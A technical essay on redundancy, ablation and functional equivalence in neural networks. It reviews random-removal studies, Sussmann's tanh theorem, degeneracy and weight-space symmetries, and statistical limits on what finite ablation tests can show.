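Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2023), in *Diffused Redundancy in Pre-trained Representations*, found extensive redundancy in the standard ResNet50, also trained on ImageNet. The two results are compatible because Nanda and colleagues ran a different test. They froze the network, randomly picked 20% of the 2,048 neurons in its penultimate layer, and trained a linear probe (a simple classifier) on their activity to sort CIFAR-10 images. They report that its accuracy came within 5% of that of a probe trained on the whole layer.

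They define diffused redundancy as the share of the layer that one can discard at random while keeping a chosen fraction $\delta$ of the full-layer accuracy:

$$\mathrm{DR} = 1 - \frac{f^{*}}{N},$$

where $N$ is the number of neurons in the layer and $f^{*}$ is the smallest subset size whose average accuracy reaches $\delta$ times that of the full layer. They estimated the average from five random subsets of each size they tried. With $\delta = 0.9$, the same ResNet50 layer scores 0.90 on CIFAR-10 and on a set of pet breeds, 0.50 on CIFAR-100, and only 0.20 on a set of flower species. The figure therefore describes a layer together with a task. Redundancy also faded as the layer narrowed, and a version with eight neurons needed almost all of them.

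Accuracy also fell unevenly across classes, which the average doesn't show. With a fifth of the neurons, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 80% to 69% for cats but only from 94% to 91% for automobiles. The average across all ten classes was about 83%, compared with 89% for the full layer, a slightly larger gap than the headline figure.

The probe measures how much information about the new task a linear classifier can read from the subset, not whether the original network still works after the removal. Nanda and colleagues trained a separate probe for each subset, so each probe's weights were fitted to the neurons it had. In the shared-load network, a probe trained on $B$ alone would learn a weight of 1 and score perfectly, although removing $A$ from the network itself raises the loss. A probe would do equally well on a copy of $x$ that the network never used. The result is closer to what Roger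 called "correlation redundancy" than to a removal test.

### Text embeddings and language models

Takeshita, Takeshita and colleagues (2025) later applied random removal to text in *Randomly Removing 50% of Dimensions in Text Embeddings has Minimal Impact*. They studied six text encoders, which turn a passage into a list of numbers called an embedding. Deleting a random half of the numbers reduced performance by less than 10% across 26 retrieval and classification tasks. The retrieval results are more direct evidence than the classification results, because a search system can compare the shortened embeddings of a query and a document without retraining anything.

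Tsukagoshi and Sasano, in *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings* (2025), attribute this kind of robustness to redundancy in the embeddings. Two of their encoders did almost as well on classification when only eight dimensions were kept. Takeshita and colleagues doubt that overlap is the reason. As they trained an encoder, the average correlation between its dimensions fell, but the share of performance it kept after losing half of them stayed about the same. They suggest instead that the robustness arises because some dimensions lower the score. In the encoder E5-large, for example, removing any one of 430 of the 1,024 dimensions improves performance on classification tasks. Random deletion would then remove helpful and harmful dimensions together, much as with offsetting errors.

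Neither observation rules out that several dimensions do the same job. The average correlation between pairs can be low even when each dimension is a mixture of many others. *Shannon observables* (2025) describes a related case, in which neurons fall into several groups and each group holds several copies of its own information. Two neurons from different groups then share little information, but the layer does not depend on any single neuron. Each harmful dimension is also weak evidence on its own, because removing one from E5-large changed the average score by only a few ten-thousandths. Noise in many small contributions could produce the same pattern.

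The same paper also tested two language models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, by deleting either half of the last hidden representation and the matching part of the output layer, without retraining.

| Test | Llama, full | Llama, halved | Qwen, full | Qwen, halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions) | 68.1% | 58.0–58.6% | 71.8% | 70.9% |
| SQuAD v2 (reading comprehension) | 51.87 | 50.07 | 50.12 | 50.07 |
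| GSM8K (school mathematics problems) | 76.4% | 0.9–1.4% | 76.6% | 1.1–4.5% |

The deletion in Qwen looks nearly harmless on MMLU but destroys performance on GSM8K. This is probably because a multiple-choice answer needs only one correct choice, while a worked solution needs a long run of acceptable tokens. If the deletion had a 1 in 20 chance of changing each token, independently of the others, a 100-token solution would stay unchanged less than 1% of the time.

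The SQuAD scores are high relative to those of the full models, but all four halved models score exactly 50.07. A system that declines every question would get the same score, because 50.07% of the test's questions have no answer. The halved models may therefore have lost the ability to answer questions altogether.

Random deletion can do harm even in embeddings. *Your CLIP has 164 dimensions of noise* (2026) studies models that match images with text, and compares removing random directions from their embeddings with removing the same number of directions that its analysis had identified as noise. CLIP ViT-L/14 lost much of its accuracy when random directions were removed, but none when the noise directions were removed. Because only a particular set of directions could be removed harmlessly, this resembles the inert case more than one where the information is spread evenly across the embedding.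 Another model, SigLIP2 ViT-L/16, improved slightly when it lost random directions, so the pattern varies between models.

### Letting the remaining weights adjust

A defender of the removal test can reply that these failures come from holding the other weights fixed. Deleting one XOR twin left a network with one unsuitable weight, and changing that weight restored the classifications. Claim 2 could be amended to require that the ablation be loss-neutral only once the remaining weights can adjust. This amendment handles any number of copies that share a load. For exact duplicates, the adjustment needs no training, because giving the survivor the sum of their outgoing weights is enough.

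The drawback of adjusting the remaining weights is that it can create a function that was not there before. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be independent inputs, each 0 or 1 equally often, with $x_1 + x_2$ as the target. If $A = x_1$ and $B = x_2$, and the network adds them, the two components do different jobs. Removing $A$ raises the loss from 0 to 0.5. Changing only $B$'s outgoing weight can lower the loss to 0.375 at best, with a weight of 1.5. But if $B$'s incoming weights can also change, training can make $B$ compute $x_1 + x_2$ by itself, which returns the loss to 0.

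| Network | Loss after removing $A$, no adjustment | $B$'s outgoing weight can change | All of $B$'s weights can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same job: $A = B = x$, output is their average | 0.125 | 0 | 0 |
| Different jobs: $A = x_1$, $B = x_2$, output is their sum | 0.5 | 0.375 | 0 |

Both networks fail the test with no adjustment and pass it with full adjustment, so only the middle column separates them. When the test allows enough adjustment, it measures what the network can relearn after losing $A$, not what $B$ was doing beforehand. The heads that survived Voita and colleagues' pruning were able to adjust this much.

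However, allowing only one outgoing weight to change is too restrictive for other kinds of redundancy. Replacing a unit that is redundant in Casper and colleagues' sense may require changing the outgoing weights of many other units. But the more weights a researcher allows to change, the easier it becomes to fit the output in some other way.

Researchers who use probes have the same disagreement. According to *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (2026), some prefer the simplest possible probe, so that success reflects the network and not the probe, while others prefer the most expressive one, because a weak probe underestimates the information present. The paper compares each trained encoder with a random one of the same architecture. A removal test with readjustment could use a similar control, which would remove a component known to do a different job, let the same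 weights change for the same amount of training, and check whether the loss recovers just as well. If it does, recovery after removing $A$ is not evidence that $B$ was already doing $A$'s job.

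## Redundancy that can be proved from the weights

In one small family of networks, "does the same job" has an exact meaning, and anyone who can read the weights can check it without an ablation. These networks have a single layer of hidden units, each of which applies the hyperbolic tangent, tanh, an S-shaped function that rises from $-1$ to 1. With one input $x$ and $h$ hidden units, the output is

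$$f_w(x) = d + \sum_{i=1}^{h} a_i \tanh(b_i x + c_i).$$

Unit $i$ has an incoming weight $b_i$, a bias $c_i$ and an outgoing weight $a_i$, and $d$ is a constant added at the end. Two such networks are functionally equivalent if they give the same output for every real input $x$, not only for the inputs in a dataset.

### When a tanh network has units to spare

A network of this kind is reducible if it meets at least one of four conditions:

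1. A unit's outgoing weight is zero.
2. A unit's incoming weight is zero, so its output is constant.
3. Two units have the same incoming weight and the same bias.
4. Two units have incoming weights and biases of equal size and opposite sign. Since $\tanh(-z) = -\tanh(z)$, one unit's output is then the negative of the other's.

Sussmann proved in 1992 that these are the only conditions under which such a network can lose a unit and still compute the same function, even if the remaining weights are adjusted. If a network meets none of them, any other network of the same size that computes the same function has the same units in a different order, with all three numbers of some units reversed in sign, or both. Such a network with three units has $3! \times 2^3 = 48$ equivalent versions, including the original.

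One unit can replace two duplicates if its output weight is the sum of theirs. If one unit contributes $2\tanh(x + 0.5)$ and another $3\tanh(x + 0.5)$, a single unit contributing $5\tanh(x + 0.5)$ can replace both. A third unit contributing $\tanh(-x - 0.5)$ would reduce the total to $4\tanh(x + 0.5)$, and one unit could still replace all three. In both cases, the output stays the same for every $x$. Deleting the first unit without adjusting the others would change the output by about 1.52 at $x = 0.5$. The twin XOR neurons needed the same kind of adjustment.

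We can delete a constant unit without changing the network's output if we add the unit's contribution to $d$. For example, if $a = 2$, $b = 0$ and $c = 1$, the unit adds $2\tanh(1)$, or about 1.52, to every output, so we add 1.52 to $d$. If we leave $d$ unchanged, replacing the unit's output with zero changes the network's output for every input, while replacing it with its average changes nothing.

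Conditions 1 and 2 involve no second unit, so a proof that a network can do without a unit shows duplication only if it rests on condition 3 or 4.

Ablation cannot find the duplicates in these networks. The output is a sum, so setting a unit to zero changes the output by exactly that unit's contribution, $a_i\tanh(b_i x + c_i)$. A unit therefore passes the removal test for every $x$ only if it contributes nothing, and a duplicate that contributes anything fails. The saturated duplicate in the earlier toy network passed only because that network capped the sum.

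Sussmann's theorem also implies that no tanh unit can equal a weighted sum of two or more others on every input, unless two of the units involved already match or one is constant. Otherwise, a network could drop a unit while meeting none of the four conditions. In the image classifiers that Casper and colleagues studied, a unit's activity could be a weighted sum of ten others across the test images. If tanh units fit such a sum on a dataset, and none of them match or are constant, the sum must fail on some other input.

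### How one unit can take over another's job

*Functional Equivalence and Path Connectivity of Reducible Hyperbolic Tangent Networks* (Farrugia-Roberts, 2023) turned the four conditions into a procedure for comparing networks. The procedure removes or merges the spare units, reverses signs until every remaining incoming weight is positive, and sorts the units by incoming weight and then bias. Two networks of the same size are functionally equivalent exactly when the procedure turns them into the same network. For example, $7\tanh(x + 0.5) + 2\tanh(-x - 0.5)$ reduces to $5\tanh(x + 0.5)$, as did the first pair of duplicates. Unlike ordinary pruning, the procedure preserves the function exactly without retraining.

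The equivalent versions of an irreducible network are isolated points in the space of weights, so one cannot move gradually from one version to another without changing the function. Adding a single spare unit makes this possible. Each row of the table lists a unit's $a$, $b$ and $c$. Unit 1 computes the whole function, and unit 2 is spare, with all three values at zero.

| Gradual change | Unit 1 afterwards | Unit 2 afterwards | Why the output stays the same |
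|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 5, 1, 0.5 | 0, 0, 0 | |
| Give unit 2 the incoming weight and bias of unit 1 | 5, 1, 0.5 | 0, 1, 0.5 | Unit 2's outgoing weight is 0 |
| Move the outgoing weight across | 0, 1, 0.5 | 5, 1, 0.5 | The two outgoing weights always add up to 5 |
| Clear unit 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 5, 1, 0.5 | Unit 1's outgoing weight is 0 |

Halfway through the transfer, each unit has an outgoing weight of 2.5. The units are then exact duplicates and neither can be removed, although one of them is blank at each end of the path.

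Farrugia-Roberts used this manoeuvre to prove that a path of constant function joins any two equivalent reducible networks of the same size. The construction runs as follows:

1. Clear the spare units in the starting network. For two duplicates, shift one's outgoing weight onto the other, then reduce the idle unit's incoming weight and bias to zero. For a constant unit, shift its contribution into $d$.
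2. If a unit has a negative incoming weight, move its job into a blank unit and then back again with the signs reversed.
3. Sort the units. To swap two of them, use a blank unit as temporary storage, as one would use an empty glass to swap the contents of two full ones.
4. The network is now in the standard form that the comparison procedure produces. The target network has the same standard form, so follow the target's own path to it in reverse.

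If at least half the units are spare, many of these moves can happen at the same time, and seven straight segments are always enough. Four shift outgoing weights (and adjust $d$ if needed). The three in between change the incoming weights of units that contribute nothing at that moment.

### Can small steps change a network's machinery?

These paths are relevant to an argument in a 2022 forum post that a team wrote after a week-and-a-half research sprint. The team proposed that a network's real internal machinery is its skeleton, meaning the weights and neurons whose removal would raise the loss. They hoped to show that large networks trained to the lowest possible loss on the same task have the same skeleton.

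The argument starts from a conjecture, which the team acknowledged was disputed, that all such networks lie on one connected ridge of equally good settings. The team expected any path between two different mechanisms to pass through hybrids that don't work. Getting past them would require a large step or a temporary rise in loss, so moving along the ridge in small steps at constant loss should leave the mechanism unchanged. The sparsest network on the ridge would then reveal the basic structure of all the others.

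The transfer between two tanh units contradicts this. The network works just as well at the halfway point, and by the team's definition the skeleton changes from unit 1 alone, to both units, to unit 2 alone. For tanh networks with one hidden layer, one could correctly reply that the same computation has only moved, as long as the function stays constant, because Sussmann's theorem guarantees that the network left after merging is the same up to the order and sign of its units.

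However, the team held only the loss constant, which allows much more to change. Take two neurons that use the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero:

$$A = \max(0, x), \qquad B = \max(0, 2x - 1).$$

Suppose the data contain only the inputs 0 and 1, the target is $x$, and the output is $(1 - t)A + tB$. Both neurons output 0 when $x = 0$ and 1 when $x = 1$, so the loss is zero for every $t$. As $t$ increases from 0 to 1 in arbitrarily small steps, the network shifts from using $A$ to using $B$. Its output for $x = 2$, which is not in the data, rises from 2 to 3, so the network ends up computing a different function with the same loss.

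The team had worried about a similar possibility, that a network might have two skeletons, each contributing to the output independently through a weakened channel. Such a network could shift its reliance from one to the other without affecting the loss. They argued that a network trained to the optimum can't have a spare skeleton, because it could use the extra machinery to lower its loss further and so would not be at the optimum.

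This answer assumes that a second mechanism has something to add. In the example of $A$ and $B$, the loss is already zero and neither neuron can improve on the other. The same is true more generally. Suppose two subnetworks $g$ and $h$ fit side by side in one network, and each alone achieves the lowest loss the whole network can reach, $L_{\min}$. Squared error and the usual classification loss are convex, which means that a blend of two outputs never does worse than the same blend of their losses:

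$$L\big((1 - t)g + th\big) \le (1 - t)L(g) + tL(h) = L_{\min}.$$

The loss of the blend also cannot be below $L_{\min}$, so it equals $L_{\min}$ at every mixing ratio. Optimality therefore guarantees that a path of constant loss connects the two skeletons, although the team had hoped it would rule out having two.

A commenter on the post made the same objection informally. If a network has plenty of unused neurons, one can gradually shape them into an entirely different model, then increase that model's contribution to the output while reducing the original's. This extends the transfer between tanh units to whole subnetworks. The commenter accepted that ordinary training would rarely produce the intermediate states, and one of the post's authors agreed that the construction works. The objection holds despite that rarity, because the post's argument was about any small steps that preserve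 the loss, not only the steps that training takes.

To test the idea, the team trained two models on CIFAR-10 and then continued training them with L1 regularisation, which adds a penalty proportional to the sum of the weights' absolute values. The penalty pulls large and small weights towards zero equally hard, so many end up at or near zero. The team tried several penalty strengths and training durations, then deleted every weight smaller than 0.01, 0.02 or 0.05. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 barely fell. This produced 56 models to compare, including the unpruned versions.

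To test whether pruning had made the two original models more alike, the team ran all 56 models on the handwritten digits of MNIST, which none had seen in training, and measured the cosine similarity between their predictions. Identical models would score 1. Most pairs scored above 0.6, but the pruned models did not clearly converge, and heavier pruning changed a model's behaviour on the digits more than light pruning did. One heavily pruned model scored below 0.6 against the rest and had also become worse at CIFAR-10.

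The pruned models respond differently to the digits, so they compute different functions, and pruning did not turn them into the same network. This is weaker evidence about whether a shared skeleton exists, because L1 regularisation may not find the sparsest network on a ridge, and the team did not check that its two models lay on the same ridge. The team concluded that either the ridges are harder to move along than they had assumed or the argument for shared machinery is wrong. The $A$ and $B$ example shows that the argument is wrong even where the ridge is easy to move along.

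### Three sources of freedom in the weights

A network is degenerate if its weights can be moved in some directions without changing its loss. In *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues (2024) argue that degeneracy obscures how networks work, because many of the numbers in a network play no part in its computation. They measure degeneracy with a behavioural loss instead of the training loss. The behavioural loss is the average squared difference between the altered network's outputs and the original's, so a change with zero behavioural loss leaves every output on the training data the same.

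Bushnaq and colleagues count the free directions by adapting a quantity from singular learning theory, a mathematical theory of models whose parameters the data do not uniquely determine. Let $V(\varepsilon)$ be the volume of nearby parameter settings with a loss below $\varepsilon$. As $\varepsilon$ approaches 0, this volume shrinks in proportion to a power of $\varepsilon$, and the learning coefficient is the exponent. With two weights and a loss of $w_1^2$, the volume is proportional to $\varepsilon^{1/2}$, so the coefficient is $1/2$. Bushnaq and colleagues define the effective number of parameters as twice the coefficient, which is 1 in this example because $w_2$ does not affect the loss.

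The effective count depends on the tolerance $\varepsilon$. For a single weight with loss $0.01w^2 + w^4$, the fourth-power term dominates when $\varepsilon$ is large, which gives a count of one half. When $\varepsilon$ is much smaller than 0.0001, the quadratic term dominates and the count rises to 1. Bushnaq and colleagues say that how to choose the tolerance is still an open problem.

They identify three structures inside a network that create free directions, without claiming the list is complete. Small examples show how each relates to duplication. In the last row, the inputs are never negative and the network has two outputs.

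| What creates the freedom | Original network | Changed network with the same outputs | Are $A$ and $B$ duplicates? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linearly dependent activations | $A = B = x$; output $A + B$ | Output $1.5A + 0.5B$ | Yes |
| Linearly dependent activations | $A = 0$ on all the data, $B = x$; output $A + B$ | Output $5A + B$ | No |
| Linearly dependent effects on the output | $A = x_1$, $B = x_2$; output $A + B$ | $A = x_1 + 0.3x_2$, $B = 0.7x_2$; output $A + B$ | No |
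| Synchronised ReLUs | $A = \max(0, x_1)$, $B = \max(0, x_2)$; outputs $A$ and $B$ | $A = \max(0, x_1 + x_2)$, $B$ as before; outputs $A - B$ and $B$ | No |

Activations are linearly dependent when some weighted sum of them is zero on every training input. Each such dependence creates one free direction for every unit in the next layer, so a layer that feeds 100 units gains 100 free directions. The dependence can come from two units that always agree, a unit that is always zero, a constant unit (if the layer also has a bias), or a unit that equals a weighted sum of ten others. Telling these cases apart requires looking at the coefficients of the sum.

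The units in the third row have the same effect on the output but compute different functions of the input. Bushnaq and colleagues detect this by measuring how the output responds to a small change in each unit's input and looking for linear dependence among the responses. Linear dependence among activations can show that two units compute the same function, and linear dependence among the responses can show that they affect the output in the same way. Two units are duplicates only if both are true. A unit with no effect on the output, such as a tanh unit with a zero outgoing weight, also makes the responses linearly dependent.

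Two ReLU neurons are synchronised if they are on for exactly the same training inputs. While both are on, they act as linear functions, so the network can mix them and undo the mixing in the next layer. Each neuron in the table carries something the other lacks, so deleting either one destroys an output. A network can therefore have free directions in weight space even when removing any neuron would change its output.

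Attention heads allow the same kind of mixing. If two heads in a layer always attend to the same positions, their value matrices, which determine what information they copy, can be mixed. Their output matrices, which write the result to the residual stream, can then be adjusted to undo the change. The heads may still copy entirely different information, so they need not be duplicates.

*Symmetries of Neural Networks* (2023), a statistician's online notebook, raises a related doubt, offered as a hunch, about interpreting single units. One unit may respond to a particular grandmother's face while an equivalent network has no unit that does, in which case training produced the readable version by luck. This doubt does not apply to irreducible tanh networks, whose units can only swap places or flip sign, but it does apply to synchronised ReLUs, which can be mixed with one another.

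All three structures are defined on the training data, so the changes they permit might alter the outputs on other data. Bushnaq and colleagues expect weight decay to reduce this risk for dependent activations, because it pushes weights that have no effect in training towards zero. Variation absent from the training data then has little effect on the network's outputs. They also expect exact dependence to be rare in real networks, so they extend their definitions to approximate cases.

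### What changes in deep ReLU networks and transformers

The four conditions account for all the redundancy in tanh networks, but only some of it in larger networks. Farrugia-Roberts expects zero, constant and proportional units to be redundant in the feed-forward layers of any architecture, and expects attention and interactions between layers to create further kinds of redundancy. Randomly chosen weights would rarely produce a reducible network, but training doesn't choose weights at random. Trained networks are more likely to be nearly reducible than exactly reducible, and Farrugia-Roberts notes that detecting near-reducibility precisely is computationally intractable.

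ReLU networks have additional freedom even with one hidden layer. One can multiply a neuron's incoming weights and bias by any positive number and divide its outgoing weights by the same number. There is also a less obvious symmetry, which Ramakrishnan (2026), in *A Complete Symmetry Classification of Shallow ReLU Networks*, derives from the identity $\max(0, z) - \max(0, -z) = z$. These two networks compute the same function:

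$$\max(0, x_1 + x_2 - 2) + \max(0, -x_1 - 1) + \max(0, -x_2 - 1) - 6,$$
$$\max(0, -x_1 - x_2 + 2) + \max(0, x_1 + 1) + \max(0, x_2 + 1) - 10.$$

The second network reverses the sign inside every neuron. If we subtract it from the first, the identity turns each pair of neurons into a linear term, and these terms add up to $-4$, which the difference between the constants cancels. At $x_1 = x_2 = 0$ both networks output $-6$, but every neuron in the first is off and every neuron in the second is on. Setting any one neuron to zero at that input leaves the first network's output unchanged but changes the second's by 1 or 2. Whether a neuron can be removed on a given input therefore depends on how the network computes its function as well as on the function itself.

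Ramakrishnan proves that this identity is the only source of extra symmetry in ReLU networks with one hidden layer, apart from simpler cases such as matching or zero units. Any setting of the weights can be changed by an arbitrarily small amount to one whose only symmetries are reordering and rescaling the units.

In deeper networks, freedom to change the weights without changing the function does not imply that a neuron is redundant. Grillo and Montúfar (2026), in *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters*, call a setting of the weights identifiable if the function determines it up to reordering and rescaling. They prove that whenever the input and every hidden layer have a width of at least two, the weight space contains a whole region of identifiable settings. But many of the same architectures also have a region where the network is minimal, meaning that no network with the same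 number of layers and fewer neurons could compute its function, yet the weights can vary continuously in ways other than rescaling without changing that function.

To build such a network, they add two neurons to the last hidden layer that are on for every possible input. If $W$ holds the pair's incoming weights and biases and $V$ holds their outgoing weights, the pair contributes $VW$ (applied to the layer's inputs and a constant 1). For an invertible two-by-two matrix $M$ close to the identity, replacing $W$ with $MW$ and $V$ with $VM^{-1}$ leaves this product unchanged. Two of the four adjustable entries in $M$ only rescale the neurons, so two new directions in weight space remain. The two neurons are synchronised on every input, not just on the training data, yet the network still needs both. Grillo and Montúfar's first open question is how much of the weight space is identifiable.

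They also give an example that removes the last defence of the skeleton argument, that a constant function at least guarantees constant machinery. The function

$$\min\big(0, \max(x_2 - x_1 + 1, -x_2)\big)$$

is made of flat pieces that meet along three straight edges. Grillo and Montúfar write out three networks with two hidden layers that compute it, and in each network a different edge comes from a neuron in the first layer. One of them has four hidden neurons and another has three. A network wide enough to hold both could start with the first version, build the second from blank neurons, and then shift the output weight across. Every step would leave the function unchanged on every possible input, but at the end a different edge would come from the first layer. The example depends on specially chosen weights. For typical weights, the edges of the function do show which neurons come earlier.

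Each attention head in a transformer has the same kind of freedom as a group of synchronised neurons. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025), a survey, lists the known symmetries of a multi-head attention layer. Reordering the heads leaves the layer's function unchanged, as does applying any invertible matrix to a head's values and reversing it in the output weights. So does a similar exchange between the queries and keys, which determine where the head attends. *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (2026) reports that, outside a negligible set of weight settings, two such layers compute the same function only if these changes turn one into the other.

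Layers with duplicated heads fall under that exception. If two heads always attend in the same way, we can shift output from one to the other without changing the layer's total output, which is neither a reordering nor a change within a single head. Because the theorem covers only typical weights, and duplicates are not typical, we can't use it to determine whether training has produced them.

Design choices also affect how freely the weights can change without changing the network's function. *Multi-Head Self Attention is a Parameter Identification Mechanism* (2026) reports that rotary position encodings, which many language models use to represent word order, partly break the symmetry between queries and keys. The paper estimates that about 90% of the parameters in some plain multi-head attention networks have "meaning", compared with 10 to 20% in work on the lottery ticket hypothesis,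 which looks for small subnetworks that can learn to match the full network. The two figures need not conflict, because changing a weight can alter the function but affect performance too little for a pruning test to detect.

Sussmann's theorem has no counterpart for whole transformers. *Identifiable Equivariant Networks are Layerwise Equivariant* (2026) compares each head to a neuron with a larger group of symmetries, and describes the identifiability of deep attention networks with the usual nonlinearity as an open problem. Farrugia-Roberts's procedure can determine whether two tanh networks with one hidden layer compute the same function, but *Provably Learning Attention with Queries* (2026) lists as an open question whether any procedure could always do so for multi-head attention.

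## What a test on a finite dataset can establish

For a tanh network with one hidden layer, researchers can tell from the weights alone whether two versions compute the same function. For a large transformer, they have to run the network with and without a component on a sample of inputs and compare the results. Matching results could support at least four claims, some much better than others.

### Four claims of rising strength

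Let $x_1, \dots, x_n$ be test inputs drawn from a distribution $P$, and let $f_{-c}$ again be the network $f$ with component $c$ ablated.

| Claim | Condition | Can a finite test establish it? |
|---|---|---|
| Equal average loss on the sample | $\Delta_D(c)$ is within a stated tolerance of zero | Yes |
| Equal outputs on the sample | $f_{-c}(x_i) = f(x_i)$ for every $i$ | Yes |
| Rarely different outputs on the distribution | $\Pr_{x \sim P}\big[f_{-c}(x) \ne f(x)\big] \le \delta$ | Yes, with a stated level of confidence |
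| Functional equivalence | $f_{-c}(x) = f(x)$ for every possible $x$ | Only in special cases |

The average loss can stay the same while outputs change, either because errors offset each other or because the score doesn't measure part of the output. *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) reports an example of the second case. Without layer 24, the language model Mistral 7B gave valid answers but followed them with rambling text, with no matching drop in its task scores.

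The inert network from earlier, with $B = x$ and $A = \max(0, x - 1)$, shows that two networks can disagree rarely or never on inputs from $P$ without being functionally equivalent. If inputs from $P$ never exceed 1, removing $A$ never changes the output on them. At $x = 2$, however, removing $A$ lowers the output from 3 to 2.

Even functional equivalence, the strongest claim, would show only that the component is removable on every input, not that another component does its job.

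### From tested inputs to untested ones

Suppose that removing $c$ changes the output on a share $p$ of the inputs that $P$ produces. The probability that $n$ independent test inputs all miss that share is $(1 - p)^n$. If $p$ were large, a test with no disagreements would be surprising, so we can rule out, with 95% confidence, every $p$ that would make such a result less than 5% likely. The boundary lies where

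$$(1 - p)^n = 0.05, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

If a test on 10,000 inputs finds no disagreement, the disagreement rate is at most about 0.03%, with 95% confidence. Lowering the bound to one in a million takes about three million inputs with no disagreement. A single disagreement among $n$ inputs raises the bound to about $4.7/n$. The bound does not depend on the size of the network, so it is the same for a toy model and a model with a trillion weights.

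Real-valued outputs almost never stay exactly the same after an ablation, so the researcher has to decide beforehand what counts as a disagreement, such as a different label or a probability that changes by more than 0.01.

The derivation assumes independent inputs. Ten thousand consecutive words from one novel share a topic and an author, so they provide much less evidence than ten thousand independent inputs. It also assumes that the researcher chose the component before seeing the results. Suppose someone tests 100 heads, and removing any one of them would change the output on a share $3/n$ of inputs. About five heads will show no change in the test by luck, and a report on those five alone would understate the risk. A bound that covers all 100 heads at once is $\ln(100/0.05)/n$, or about $7.6/n$. Testing the chosen heads again on fresh data also avoids this selection bias.

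With language models, it matters what we count as one input. Even a disagreement rate of 0.03% per predicted token means an average of about 2.5 changed predictions in an answer of 8,192 tokens. If people will use whole answers, it makes more sense to test those. If the model always chooses its most probable token and sixty independent answers stay identical, the test puts an upper bound of 5% on the share of changed answers.

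The bound limits how often the output changes, but it doesn't limit how much damage each change does. If 0.03% of answers change, a service that handles a million requests a day could give 300 changed answers.

It also applies only to $P$. Let $Q$ be the distribution of inputs the network receives in use. If no set of inputs is more than $k$ times as likely under $Q$ as under $P$, the disagreement rate under $Q$ is at most $k$ times the rate under $P$. With $k = 10$, a rate of 0.03% under $P$ means a rate of at most 0.3% under $Q$, which may be acceptable. But if $Q$ includes inputs that $P$ never produces, no value of $k$ satisfies this condition, and a larger sample from $P$ doesn't help.

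### Finite tests that settle equivalence

If a network has few enough possible inputs, we can test them all. A network that adds two numbers modulo 113 has $113^2 = 12{,}769$ possible inputs. If an ablation changes none of the outputs, the original and ablated networks are equivalent on the whole task, and no statistics are necessary. Testing every input is rarely possible for text. The small transformer that Turner and colleagues studied has a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens, so there are $4{,}096^{10}$, or about $10^{36}$, possible sequences of ten tokens.

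A finite test can also establish what a function does on infinitely many inputs if we know what kind of function it is. Two straight lines that agree at two points agree everywhere. A ReLU network is made of linear pieces, so enough well-placed points might determine it in a similar way. *An Embedding of ReLU Networks and an Analysis of their Identifiability* (Stock and Gribonval, 2021) derives conditions under which a deep ReLU network's outputs on a finite set of inputs locally identify it. "Locally" means that no nearby setting of the weights gives the same outputs, apart from those that rescale or reorder neurons. A more distant setting may still give the same outputs, just as the equation $w^2 = 4$ fixes $w$ near 2 without excluding $-2$.

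*Local Identifiability of Deep ReLU Neural Networks* (2022) notes that Stock and Gribonval proved that a finite set of inputs can locally identify a network's parameters, but gave no way to find such a set or to check a given sample. The paper provides a test of whether a given finite sample locally identifies the parameters. It also notes that no known algorithm could fully recover a deep ReLU network from a finite sample.

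These results are of limited use for ablation, because setting a component's weights to zero is usually a large change and local identifiability rules out only nearby alternatives. The guarantee also does not hold for many of the networks that interest us most. If two neurons are duplicates, no sample of any size can identify the weights, because shifting outgoing weight between them leaves the function unchanged.

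Formal verification doesn't require identifying the weights. Suppose we want to know whether removing $A$ from the inert network changes the output anywhere between $x = 0$ and $x = 2$. A solver searches that range for an input on which the intact and ablated networks differ. It splits the range at $x = 1$, where $A$ switches on. Up to that point both networks output $x$, so they don't differ. Above it, the intact network outputs $2x - 1$ and the ablated one outputs $x$, so the solver returns a counterexample. If it had found no difference in either part, it would have proved the networks equivalent on every input in the range, of which there are infinitely many.

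Checking exactly whether two ReLU networks compute the same function can take a long time because there are so many cases. Each ReLU can be on or off, so two networks with 20 hidden neurons each have up to $2^{40}$ joint patterns, about a trillion, and each pattern is a separate linear problem. Solvers can discard many patterns early, but the general problem is NP-hard, so no known method avoids exponential growth in the worst case. Transformers also include operations that don't break into linear pieces, such as the softmax that normalises attention scores.

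### Stable accuracy, changed predictions

Outside these special cases, researchers can learn something by testing a removal on a second dataset or by examining more than the average on the first. Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019), in *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, took the second approach with image classifiers. They trained 30 networks on ImageNet without pruning and 30 at each of several levels of pruning, which gradually set the smallest weights to zero during training. For each test image, they compared the most common label from the unpruned networks with the most common label from the pruned networks.

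| Change to the network | Average accuracy | Images whose most common label changed | Classes with a significant relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.68% | – | – |
| 30% of weights removed | 76.46% | 1,819 | 68 |
| 50% removed | 75.87% | 2,193 | 170 |
| 70% removed | 75.02% | 3,073 | 372 |
| 90% removed | 72.60% | 5,136 | 637 |
| No weights removed, numbers stored in 16 bits | 76.65% | 2,019 | 58 |

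Hooker and colleagues found that at 90% pruning, accuracy fell by about 4 percentage points, but the most commonly predicted label changed on 10.27% of the test images. Some of these labels must have changed from wrong to right, or from one wrong label to another. The losses in accuracy were much more concentrated in a few classes than the gains were.

The results at 30% are much weaker. Storing the weights less precisely removes nothing and hardly affects accuracy, yet it changed more labels than 30% pruning did. Close votes among the 30 networks may therefore account for around 2,000 changes. A test at the 5% level would flag about 50 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes by chance, not far below the 68 flagged here. Hooker and colleagues also trained each pruned network separately, so its remaining weights could adapt, unlike in an ablation. The study shows how much a small change in average accuracy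 can hide, but it doesn't show what a particular weight did in a particular network.

Yin, Jaiswal and colleagues (2023), in *Junk DNA Hypothesis*, deleted weights from trained networks. In one experiment, the language model Vicuna-7B answered multiple-choice questions from the MMLU benchmark. Deleting the smallest 14% of its weights did not lower its score when five worked examples preceded each question, but it did when there were no examples. The questions came from the same benchmark in both cases, so even a change of prompt can make a harmless removal harmful.

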